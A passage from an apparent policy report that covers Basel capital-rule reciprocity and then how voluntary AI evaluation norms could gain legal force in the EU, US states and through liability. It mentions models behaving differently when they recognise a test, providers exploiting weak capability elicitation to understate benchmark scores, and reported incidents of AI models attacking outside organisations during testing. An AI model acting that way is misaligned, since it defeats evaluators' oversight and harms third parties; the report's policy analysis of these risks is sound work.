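If B applies the rule, A gets 3 by applying it and 2 by waiting, so A applies it. The same is true for B, so mutual compliance is stable. Mutual delay is also stable, because if B waits, A gets −1 by applying the rule and 0 by waiting. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will apply the rule with probability p, A can expect 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, from applying it and 2p from waiting. Applying is better only if p is above one half. A rival can therefore cause delay by leaving its plans unclear, even if everyone would prefer mutual compliance.

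Now suppose that nobody restricts the banks of a jurisdiction that waits, so it keeps the whole gain of 4.

| | B applies | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A waits** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B now each do better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and get 0, although they would each get 3 if both complied. Changing the payoff for waiting while the other side complies turns the first game into the second. Mutual compliance can last if this payoff is below 3, but it breaks down if the payoff is higher.

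The numbers are invented. Real regulators also deal with each other repeatedly, so a jurisdiction may implement a rule it would rather delay because it fears later retaliation.

### The 1987 agreement and the threat behind it

Basel I grew out of a deal between the United States and the United Kingdom. In 1983 Congress told American regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks and to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen theirs. Talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly, and in January 1987 the American agencies and the Bank of England published a joint proposal with a common definition of capital and common risk weights.

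The United States and the United Kingdom controlled access to New York and London, which a large international bank could hardly leave. Their hint that they might exclude foreign banks without equivalent capital therefore put pressure on Japan and Germany. In game terms, it lowered the payoff for waiting. The Basel Committee published a draft accord in December 1987 and the final text in July 1988, which set a minimum capital ratio of 8% from the end of 1992.

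Oatley and Nabors argue that the accord's main effect was to shift costs onto foreign banks. American politicians could tighten the rules at home without making American banks less competitive, because the same requirement would bind foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which operated with less capital. On their account, Japan lost from mutual compliance and agreed only because exclusion would have been worse.

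The Committee gave a more flattering account in the accord itself, saying that it aimed to make the international banking system sounder and more stable and to reduce competitive inequality between banks. By this account every country gained, because one bank's failure can hurt banks abroad, as Herstatt's did in 1974.

Even a country that expects to gain from mutual compliance may need threatening, because in the second game each side still prefers to wait. The threat could therefore in principle have left everyone better off, so it doesn't by itself show that Oatley and Nabors are right. Japan probably preferred no accord at all, which is better evidence for their account. Its negotiators won a concession that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares towards their capital. This kept the accord's cost to Japanese banks low while the Tokyo stock market was rising, but the cost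 rose once the market fell. The United States and the United Kingdom also lost interest in uniform capital standards after their banks had recapitalised, which would be odd if stability had been their main aim. Oatley and Nabors therefore explain the American motive better, although the accord may also have made some banks safer.

### The American proposals from 2023 to 2026

The Basel Committee agreed the final part of Basel III in 2017 and, during the pandemic, extended the deadline by a year to 1 January 2023. The American agencies did not propose their version until July 2023. The proposal would have raised the common equity tier 1 (CET1) requirement, which covers the best-quality capital, by an estimated 19% for American global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

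After strong opposition, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version in *The Next Steps on Capital* (2024). His changes would have cut the increase from 19% to 9%, according to PwC's *Basel III endgame* (2024). The agencies never issued that version.

Michelle Bowman later took over Barr's post, and in March 2026 the agencies started again with three proposals, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). One would apply the final part of Basel III to the largest banks. Another would revise the simpler rules that cover most other banks. The third, from the Federal Reserve alone, would change the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for G-SIBs.

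The Federal Reserve's staff estimated the effects in a memo to its board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). The table compares their figures for the largest banks with the earlier ones. Each percentage is a change in the total CET1 capital that the rules require.

| Version | Banks covered by the estimate | What the estimate includes | Change in required CET1 |
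|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | G-SIBs | Basel III | +19% |
| September 2024 outline | G-SIBs | Basel III and the surcharge | +9% |
| March 2026 proposals | Largest banks (Categories I and II) | Basel III alone | +1.4% |
| | | Basel III and the surcharge | −2.4% |
| | | Basel III, the surcharge and proposed stress-test changes | −4.8% |

A 4.8% cut would reduce a total CET1 requirement of $100 billion for these banks to $95.2 billion, which is different from lowering their capital ratios by 4.8 percentage points. The change also varies widely between banks. Its standard deviation among the nine banking groups in Categories I and II was about 8.7%, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026), so some could face an increase.

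Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, contrasts the 4.8% decrease with the 19% increase of 2023. The contrast shows the change in policy but exaggerates the retreat from Basel III, because the newer figure also includes the surcharge and the stress tests. The closest equivalent to the 19% increase is a 1.4% increase. The whole net decrease comes from requirements outside the 2017 package.

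Bowman (2026) argued in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* that American surcharges had drifted away from the international method and that the proposal would bring them closer to it. Barr, who remained on the board, replied that the United States had adopted a second, stricter method on purpose. If Bowman is right, the proposed cut to the surcharge would remove a burden that foreign rivals never had and would be consistent with the international standard, but it would still leave the largest American banks with less required capital.

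The Federal Reserve had not adopted final rules by 6 December 2026. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that it was preparing to finalise them and that doing so would give banks more certainty in planning their capital (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The board was scheduled to vote on 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The percentages for 2026 therefore describe proposals. The 4.8% figure also relies on the Federal Reserve's proposed changes to its stress tests, rather than the final changes it adopted on 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

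### Barr's "race to the bottom"

Barr voted against all three proposals in March. He counted over 20 material departures from Basel III that would lower requirements, and he feared they could start a "race to the bottom" among jurisdictions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

Barr's main example was market risk, where the American proposal dropped the Basel output floor and used the standardised result as a ceiling. If the standardised approach gave a bank a requirement of $10 billion, the bank would have to meet only $10 billion even if its own models gave $12 billion, and only $5 billion if they gave $5 billion. Barr expected other jurisdictions to drop the floor too.

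Cecily Boggs, of the staff, gave the board a more reassuring view, saying that the proposal, with all its adjustments, would still set higher requirements overall than the Basel standards. Bowman added that its largest departure from those standards was to abolish internal models for credit risk, which would make American requirements higher than those of foreign competitors.

Barr and the staff could both be right, because the proposal is stricter in some areas and looser in others. But for reciprocity, overall strictness matters less than the rules for the business where banks from different countries compete. Stricter rules for American mortgages do little to reassure a French regulator worried about losing derivatives business to New York.

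Even for trading, whether capital requirements rise or fall depends on which activities are counted. Ben Ranish, a staff member, told Barr that CET1 requirements for market risk alone would fall by about 6% once the stress-test changes were included. For a wider group of trading activities, which adds derivatives and the related operational risk, they would rise moderately. Foreign regulators could cite the fall to justify easing their own rules or the rise to defend them.

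The board members also disagreed about how much comparison with other countries should matter. Lisa Cook said that American participation in international standard-setting helped American banks compete on a level playing field. Bowman thought the board should put less weight on consistency with the international text and more on whether a departure from it was reasonable and matched the risk. Yet even she, in a speech a week earlier, had compared the small increase from the Basel III proposal with the one expected in the United Kingdom.

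### Europe and Britain wait for the United States

The EU has applied most of the final package since 1 January 2025, but not the market risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The European Commission postponed these rules by one year in 2024 and by another in 2025, which used up the two years of delay that EU law allowed.

On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a different kind of relief in a delegated act, which it can adopt under powers in existing legislation. The new market risk rules would apply from 1 January 2027, but for three years a multiplier would offset the increase for banks whose capital requirements rose under them. The Commission explained in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that "delays in the FRTB implementation by major jurisdictions have raised concerns over competitive distortions". The European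 Parliament and the Council had three months to object and could extend that period by another three.

Suppose a bank needs €1 billion of capital for market risk under the old rules and €1.3 billion under the new ones. A multiplier of about 0.77 brings the requirement back to €1 billion. The bank still has to run the new calculation, but it needs no extra capital for now.

The EU had thus built reciprocity into its own law. Legislators accepted the market risk standard but gave the Commission power to delay or adjust it, and the Commission used that power when rival jurisdictions fell behind. The EU's approach resembles that of a player in the first game who complies only if the other does. It also gives banks an incentive to lobby for further relief whenever a rival jurisdiction delays.

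The United Kingdom delayed more of the package. It first planned to start on 1 January 2025, but after three postponements the date is now 1 January 2027. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority announced the third postponement in January 2025, citing uncertainty about American timing as well as competitiveness and growth. It later delayed the market risk rules on internal models by another year.

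| Jurisdiction | First planned start for market risk rules | Latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027, with capital increases offset for three years |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for internal models |
| United States | 1 July 2025 | No date in the March 2026 proposal |

The missing American date matters because European and British regulators were waiting for one. In the first game, a jurisdiction complies only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. An American proposal without a date gave those regulators little help in judging whether the United States would comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, also point out that risk teams inside banks struggle to get money and staff for a project that has no deadline.

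### Why market risk fell behind

Most of the final Basel III package took effect in most Basel Committee members, but fewer than half of the members had the market risk rules in force by September 2026.

Competition is a plausible reason for the gap. A bank can move a derivatives trade from Frankfurt to New York far more easily than it can move a Frankfurt mortgage, so a jurisdiction that delays its market risk rules can help its banks win business from abroad. The EU could apply the credit risk rules before the United States had adopted its own because European banks were unlikely to lose many home loans to American ones. In the game, the payoff from applying the credit risk rules alone would then be above 0 instead of −1, and a jurisdiction would apply them whatever its rival did.

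The market risk rules are also unusually complicated, and banks need new data and software to apply them. This would explain some delay even without competition, and the Commission's act includes some operational relief. But complexity can't explain the multiplier, because European banks will still have to apply the complicated rules in 2027. The multiplier removes only the extra capital requirement, which would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

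The stated reason may still be partly an excuse. The EU kept its discount for loans to small firms and its exemptions for derivatives for years when it could not point to a rival's delay, and European banks would welcome lower requirements whatever the United States did. The Commission also describes the EU as having fully implemented all the other standards, without mentioning the temporary concessions on the output floor.

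Not every jurisdiction copies the slowest. Canada, for example, started applying the market risk rules in early 2024 without waiting for the United States. But competition can also affect other parts of the package. In February 2025 Canada's banking supervisor stopped raising its output floor until further notice so that it could consider other jurisdictions' timetables.

American banks and their allies started the delay by defeating the 2023 proposal at home, much as small banks had delayed Basel II. Reciprocity then spread the delay abroad, because European and British regulators treated an American political dispute as a reason to change their own timetables. This fits Verdier's view that domestic interests prevail when a standard becomes expensive for a powerful country, and it also suggests that other countries may then follow.

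### What keeps a reciprocal rule in place

Reciprocity only works if a jurisdiction loses something by delaying. In 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom could threaten to exclude foreign banks from the two most important financial centres. When the United States fell behind on final Basel III, the EU eased its own rule and did not restrict American banks' access to its market. Restrictions would have been expensive for European companies that depend on those banks for trading and finance, and the United States could have retaliated. Reciprocity therefore works best when the jurisdiction with the largest market supports the standard, and it offers no obvious remedy when that jurisdiction delays.

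Reciprocity also depends on how easily the business covered by the rule can move between jurisdictions. If none of it can move, regulators have little reason to care what their rivals do, and something else must support the standard. If it can move very easily, the gain from delaying the rule may be too large for mutual compliance to last. Reciprocity holds most easily when mobility is moderate or when penalties offset the gain.

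Each jurisdiction must also be able to see what the others have done and when they will do the rest. A common start date helps if the jurisdictions with the largest banks all commit to it in binding law. If one of them has only a proposal, the others have to guess what it will adopt and when, and they can present their own delay as caution.

The EU's multiplier is temporary relief that would lapse at the end of 2029 if it starts on time. But the Commission has said it will watch other major jurisdictions before it settles its long-term approach, and the American proposal has no output floor for market risk. Even if the United States adopts its rule promptly and delay is no longer a concern, European banks could therefore have a new argument for keeping the relief, which is that their American rivals follow a weaker standard.

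## Voluntary AI evaluation norms and the laws that could give them force

ICH guidelines and Basel standards could rely on existing systems of approval and licensing. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task, mostly don't need approval or a licence. The norms for testing these models also come from a much younger network, and few of its members are regulators.

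The AI evaluation network brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Most members do research and testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has no regulations to enforce. The EU is the main exception, because its member body, the AI Office, also supervises AI developers.

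### What the network asks of evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is a soft standard for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It does not commit the network's members to apply it in their own countries, whereas Basel Committee members must apply that committee's standards in theirs. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It assumes that the evaluator uses an existing test, or benchmark, instead of writing a new one.

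Suppose a government hires an evaluator to measure how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and defines what it measures, which the network calls the construct. "Chemistry ability" would be too vague a construct, because recalling facts and planning an experiment are different skills.

The evaluator then checks whether a benchmark measures that construct. To do this, the evaluator reads some of the questions, checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and considers whether the model saw them in training. If every leading model scores 98% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them.

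The next step is capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. A model might score 50% because it answers in the wrong format, then 70% once the evaluator rewrites the instructions. The evaluator should make these adjustments using different questions from those in the final test. Otherwise the prompts may be tailored to the test questions, and the score will be too high.

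During the test, the evaluator keeps full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and records the model version, provider, test code version and all settings. The evaluator also reads transcripts for errors, such as the model looking up answers online, refusing harmless questions or showing signs that it detected that it was being tested. The provider may also have served a degraded version of the model, so the network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

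### What the document leaves out

The network excluded several kinds of test that matter more for safety. The guidance doesn't cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, or safeguard tests, in which evaluators try to bypass a model's protections. It also omits propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation and still not know whether a model would attack a computer system if given the chance.

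The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The network sets no score above which a model is too dangerous to release, so a developer can run a sound test, get an alarming result and release the model while still following the guidance.

The network built on *NIST AI 800-2*, a voluntary American guide to benchmark tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The network follows the order of the first two and adds advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. It repeatedly refers readers to the draft for detail, so part of an international norm depends on a text that NIST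 had not finished when the network cited it.

The members agreed on general principles before they agreed on methods. In February 2026 they listed the points they agreed on, such as clear objectives and reproducible results, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled what evaluators should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be or how to test whole AI systems rather than models. They plan to work on agentic tests next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

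### Which practices an outsider could check

Regulators and courts can enforce a practice only if they can tell whether an evaluator followed it. Some of the network's recommendations are much easier to check than others.

| Practice | Evidence an inspector could request | What the inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tuning and final questions separate | A list of the questions in each set | Whether any question appears in both |
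| Keep full logs and settings | The files | Whether they are complete |
| Report uncertainty | A margin of error for each score | Whether it is there and correctly calculated |
| Check the automated grader against human judgement | Both sets of grades for a sample | How far they agree, but not how much agreement is enough |
| Elicit capability | A record of the settings tried | How much the evaluator tried, but not whether it was enough |
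| Choose a relevant benchmark | A written justification | Whether one exists, but hardly whether it is right |

A law requiring that the sets of test questions not overlap would be better than one fixing their sizes. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 200 questions might therefore leave 46 for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for all 200 questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Fixing the percentages in law would make some small tests less accurate, a harm that a ban on overlap would avoid.

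The network also has not settled which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Until it does, an evaluator that skips a step can plausibly claim to have followed the guidance as far as its budget allowed.

Checking even the checkable practices requires access to the evidence. Logs can contain dangerous information about weapons or hacking, and Canada's institute has argued for being open about methods while withholding such details. An official inspector could see full logs that often could not be made public.

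### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Their providers, the companies that place them on the EU market, must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers may follow a code of practice to show compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't suspend or defer these obligations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

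Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities, and the network's practices match them well.

| Requirement in the code | Meaning | Related network practices |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test itself | Separate tuning questions, enough questions, repeated trials, reading transcripts |
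| External validity | The result is a guide to behaviour outside the test | Realistic tasks, reporting signs that the model knew it was being tested |
| Reproducibility | Others can obtain consistent results | Logs, settings, labelled code versions |

This match does not make the network's document an accepted way to comply. The code mentions the network, under its old name, only as a possible source of information about risks, and only if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Best practice means what providers accept as best, so a text that government institutes call best practice doesn't automatically qualify. A provider could instead cite other guidance, such as RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which addresses the same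 three qualities and also covers studies with human participants.

The code also does not apply its rules on rigour to the lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, that providers run throughout a model's development. The network's guidance would therefore matter mostly for benchmarks in the full assessment that a provider must complete before release.

At that stage, benchmark scores can help decide whether a provider needs independent external evaluation. The provider may skip it if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and one condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Suppose the reference model scores 60%, and the new one scores 58% with a default prompt but 70% after proper elicitation. The provider could use the 58% score to support its claim to the exemption, even though the 70% score would rule it out. The network's advice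 on elicitation would be most useful here, because the provider has a reason to do it badly.

### How a network practice could become the accepted method

A network practice could gain force in the EU in three stages, the first of which needs no change in the law. Under the code, a provider that relies on a best practice to comply must record why it chose that practice, and it could cite the network's document in that record. The AI Office would find it awkward to reject a method the EU had helped to agree on, although it could still decide the method was insufficient for a particular risk.

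The AI Office could then endorse the practice in guidance or in a revised code. The AI Act requires the Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes (INNOQ, *Article 56*) and to encourage their revision as new standards emerge (Springlex). The experts who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with guidance in between. The Commission can also approve a code and give it general validity across the EU (recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

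The last stage is a harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a suitable one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. These organisations often adopt international standards, so the network's practices might enter a harmonised standard through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to its call for comments, NIST has been preparing a draft on AI testing that is meant to fit with ISO standards. It plans to hand the draft to a private standards body, according to BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing and Evaluation*. If the standards organisations are too slow, the Commission can write common specifications itself, and *Recital 121* of the Act encourages it to work with international partners when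 it does.

A provider could still use another method at every stage, but it would have more to explain. In an invented example, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would pay €6 million more to test as the network recommends. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. On the cost test, the provider should follow the recommendation if departing from it raises the chance of that fine by more than one percentage point. For a more realistic fine of €60 million, the threshold would be ten points. At present the increase is probably close to zero, because the code doesn't treat the network's document as the expected method. A harmonised standard could raise it considerably.

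### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex) gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. This makes it easier for a practice to become the norm, because a provider has to satisfy one authority instead of 27 national ones.

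The Commission's early enforcement has concerned a different problem, attacks by AI models on outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but the Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

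Lawyers have questioned whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, providers could run the most dangerous tests beyond the Commission's reach. A fine would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers. But it would reveal little about how the Commission judges a benchmark, because the incidents involved agents, which the network's guidance does not cover.

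Detection is another weakness. In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Without that capacity, a poorly run test is likely to go unnoticed, and the maximum fine matters much less.

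### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name *NIST AI 800-2* or the network's document, though both could be relevant.

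A developer could easily meet the duty to describe its approach by writing that it consults published guidance where appropriate. But SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises to follow the network's practices and then ignores them may therefore break the law. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because ignoring the practices would not break a vaguer promise. The penalty for each violation is also small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to face these duties.

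Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If two large states ask about standards, developers have more reason to prepare one good answer, but neither state specifies what that answer must contain.

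Federal law could displace both statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so pre-emption depends on the courts and Congress. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That probably makes a ban on state rules with no federal replacement less likely. A federal law that replaced the state rules with a national duty to follow NIST's guidance would give the network's practices more force than either state has.

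### Who can refuse a model

Unlike a new drug, a general-purpose model does not need a regulator's approval before its release in the EU. A provider that follows the code must send the AI Office a report on its model before release, but the provider itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later, but it then has to act against a product that people already use. In Parrillo's comparison, pesticide makers followed guidance much less closely once their products were in use.

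The rules are stricter when AI is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain machines or medical devices. An independent body must then approve it before sale. The assessor could ask for tests that follow the network's practices, but it judges the whole system in its intended use, which the network has only partly covered.

California and New York do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The closest American equivalent to such a requirement is public procurement, because an agency can refuse to buy a model that lacks acceptable test results. NIST wants its draft to inform these purchasing decisions. An agency could require logs, separate tuning questions and margins of error in its contracts, and those terms would bind the seller under ordinary contract law.

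Suppose the required evaluation costs a developer $1 million and the contract would bring a profit of $40 million. The developer should pay for the evaluation if it has more than a 2.5% chance of winning. The requirement puts strong pressure on a company that wants the contract, but none on one that sells only to consumers. An agency may also waive the requirement if it has only one suitable supplier.

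A 1995 US statute generally requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. These bodies are open to interested parties and have appeals procedures. The network's document would not easily qualify because it came from a small group of government institutes, but a standard that a private body developed from NIST's draft might. An agency could still copy the network's practices into a contract, though it would have less legal encouragement to do so.

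### Published practice as evidence of negligence

Courts could give the network's practices some force without any new law. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published practice can be evidence of what that involves, though it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather forecasts because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible. An AI developer could likewise lose despite following the network's document in full, if an obvious and inexpensive further test would have revealed the danger.

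A claimant could more easily use a departure from the practices against a defendant, but would also have to show that the departure caused the harm. How hard that is depends on the kind of error. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the final questions makes the model look more capable than it is, which could hurt a hospital that relies on the score. Poor elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is, and could hide its ability to help with a cyberattack. In that case, the claimant would have to prove that a better test would have led the developer to withhold the model or protect it better, which is hard when the network sets no threshold for action.

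Evaluators, as well as developers, may be liable. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. By analogy, an evaluator that publicly vouched for a model after a careless test could face a claim from someone who relied on that endorsement. Evaluators can reduce this risk by limiting their claims to what they tested, as the network advises.

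The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A voluntary document can't trigger that presumption by itself. Claims arise only after someone has been hurt and then take years, so insurers and cautious lawyers may respond to the network's practices well before any court does.

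### Why trade law offers little help

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can turn a voluntary international standard into a constraint on governments. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru won a case against European rules that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. The EU had failed to base its rules on a voluntary international food standard, which allowed other species to be sold as sardines if the name included a qualifier.

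The network's document would probably not count as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that such a standard must come from a body open to the relevant institutions of at least all WTO members. It therefore ruled out an agreement that new countries could join only by invitation. The AI evaluation network has ten members, and nothing suggests that every WTO member is entitled to join. An ISO standard with the same content would have a much better chance of qualifying.

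The agreement covers goods, but most customers use AI models over the internet, which looks more like a service. WTO rules on services also refer to international standards, but they too require the standard-setting body to have open membership. Even with a qualifying standard, trade law would only limit how a government regulates. It could make national testing rules more alike, but it would not oblige a government to require testing.

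### Freezing immature methods

Legislators who give these practices legal force now might lock in methods that soon become outdated. Benchmarks lose their value as models improve. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the network admits that nobody can yet reliably measure this recognition when a model gives no outward sign of it. A provider that passed an outdated but legally approved test could claim to have done its duty and would have little reason to pay for a better one.

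American guidance is also still changing. In 2026 NIST proposed another framework, which encourages organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on uniform tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Customised tests may suit each user better, but they hinder one of the network's main aims, which is to compare results across models.

The usual reply is that a law can cite a document whose authors keep revising it. European law already does this with the ICH's guideline on clinical trials. The network moved from a list of principles to detailed guidance in about five months, far faster than most legislatures could amend a statute.

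But a law of this kind gives influence to whoever revises the document. The United States belongs to the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will use it to "advocate for U.S. interests". If European law automatically followed each new version, American officials could help loosen a European duty without a vote in the European Parliament. U.S. federal agencies avoid this problem because they may incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document into their regulations. However, an agency must act again to adopt each new edition, so its rules may remain tied to an outdated one.

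The code requires valid, reproducible and state-of-the-art evaluations without prescribing a method. Such a duty can't go out of date the way a prescribed method can, but it gives providers more room to dispute what it means and makes a breach harder for the Commission to prove. Legislators could reduce this difficulty by fixing in law only the practices that are easy to check and unlikely to age. Full logs, separate tuning questions and margins of error would still be useful if every current benchmark became obsolete. The choice of benchmark and the techniques for eliciting capability change much faster and are better left to guidance.

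## Endorsement, outside assessment and market pressure applied to AI evaluation norms

Where no law prescribes a particular test, AI developers can still face pressure from governments' endorsements, outside assessors, published scores, customers, investors and rivals. As of the end of 2026, each of these pressures exists in some form. Most lack something that made the equivalent pressure work in finance, such as an assessor that no one can refuse or a customer that answers to a regulator.

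### Promises at the AI summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government was still adding names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025, as more companies joined. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

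The Seoul promise set a deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks, but no official body monitored whether they did. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list contained frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework covering AI that runs on its devices, and six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

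The figure of 12 out of 20 overstates the Seoul summit's effect, because some companies had acted before it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first frameworks to September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before Seoul. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the French summit opened, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The G20's deadline for Basel III likewise affected the timing of the rules more than their content.

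METR's list records only that a framework exists, and METR warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement. A company can also keep its Seoul commitments without following any particular testing method. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would need formal regulation to back them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

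The G7's Hiroshima process has a better reporting system but no deadline. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should test their models and have independent testers do so too. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies can choose to answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers without grading them. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, but a common questionnaire makes it easier to notice when a company changes its answer or stops answering.

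| Endorsement | What companies promised about testing | Deadline | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Internal and independent external testing | None | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | A framework with risk thresholds | The French summit, February 2025 | No official one |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Nothing new; governments signed a general declaration without the United States and the United Kingdom | None | None |
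| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Better evaluation across languages and cultures | None | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | An external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A government task force, informally |

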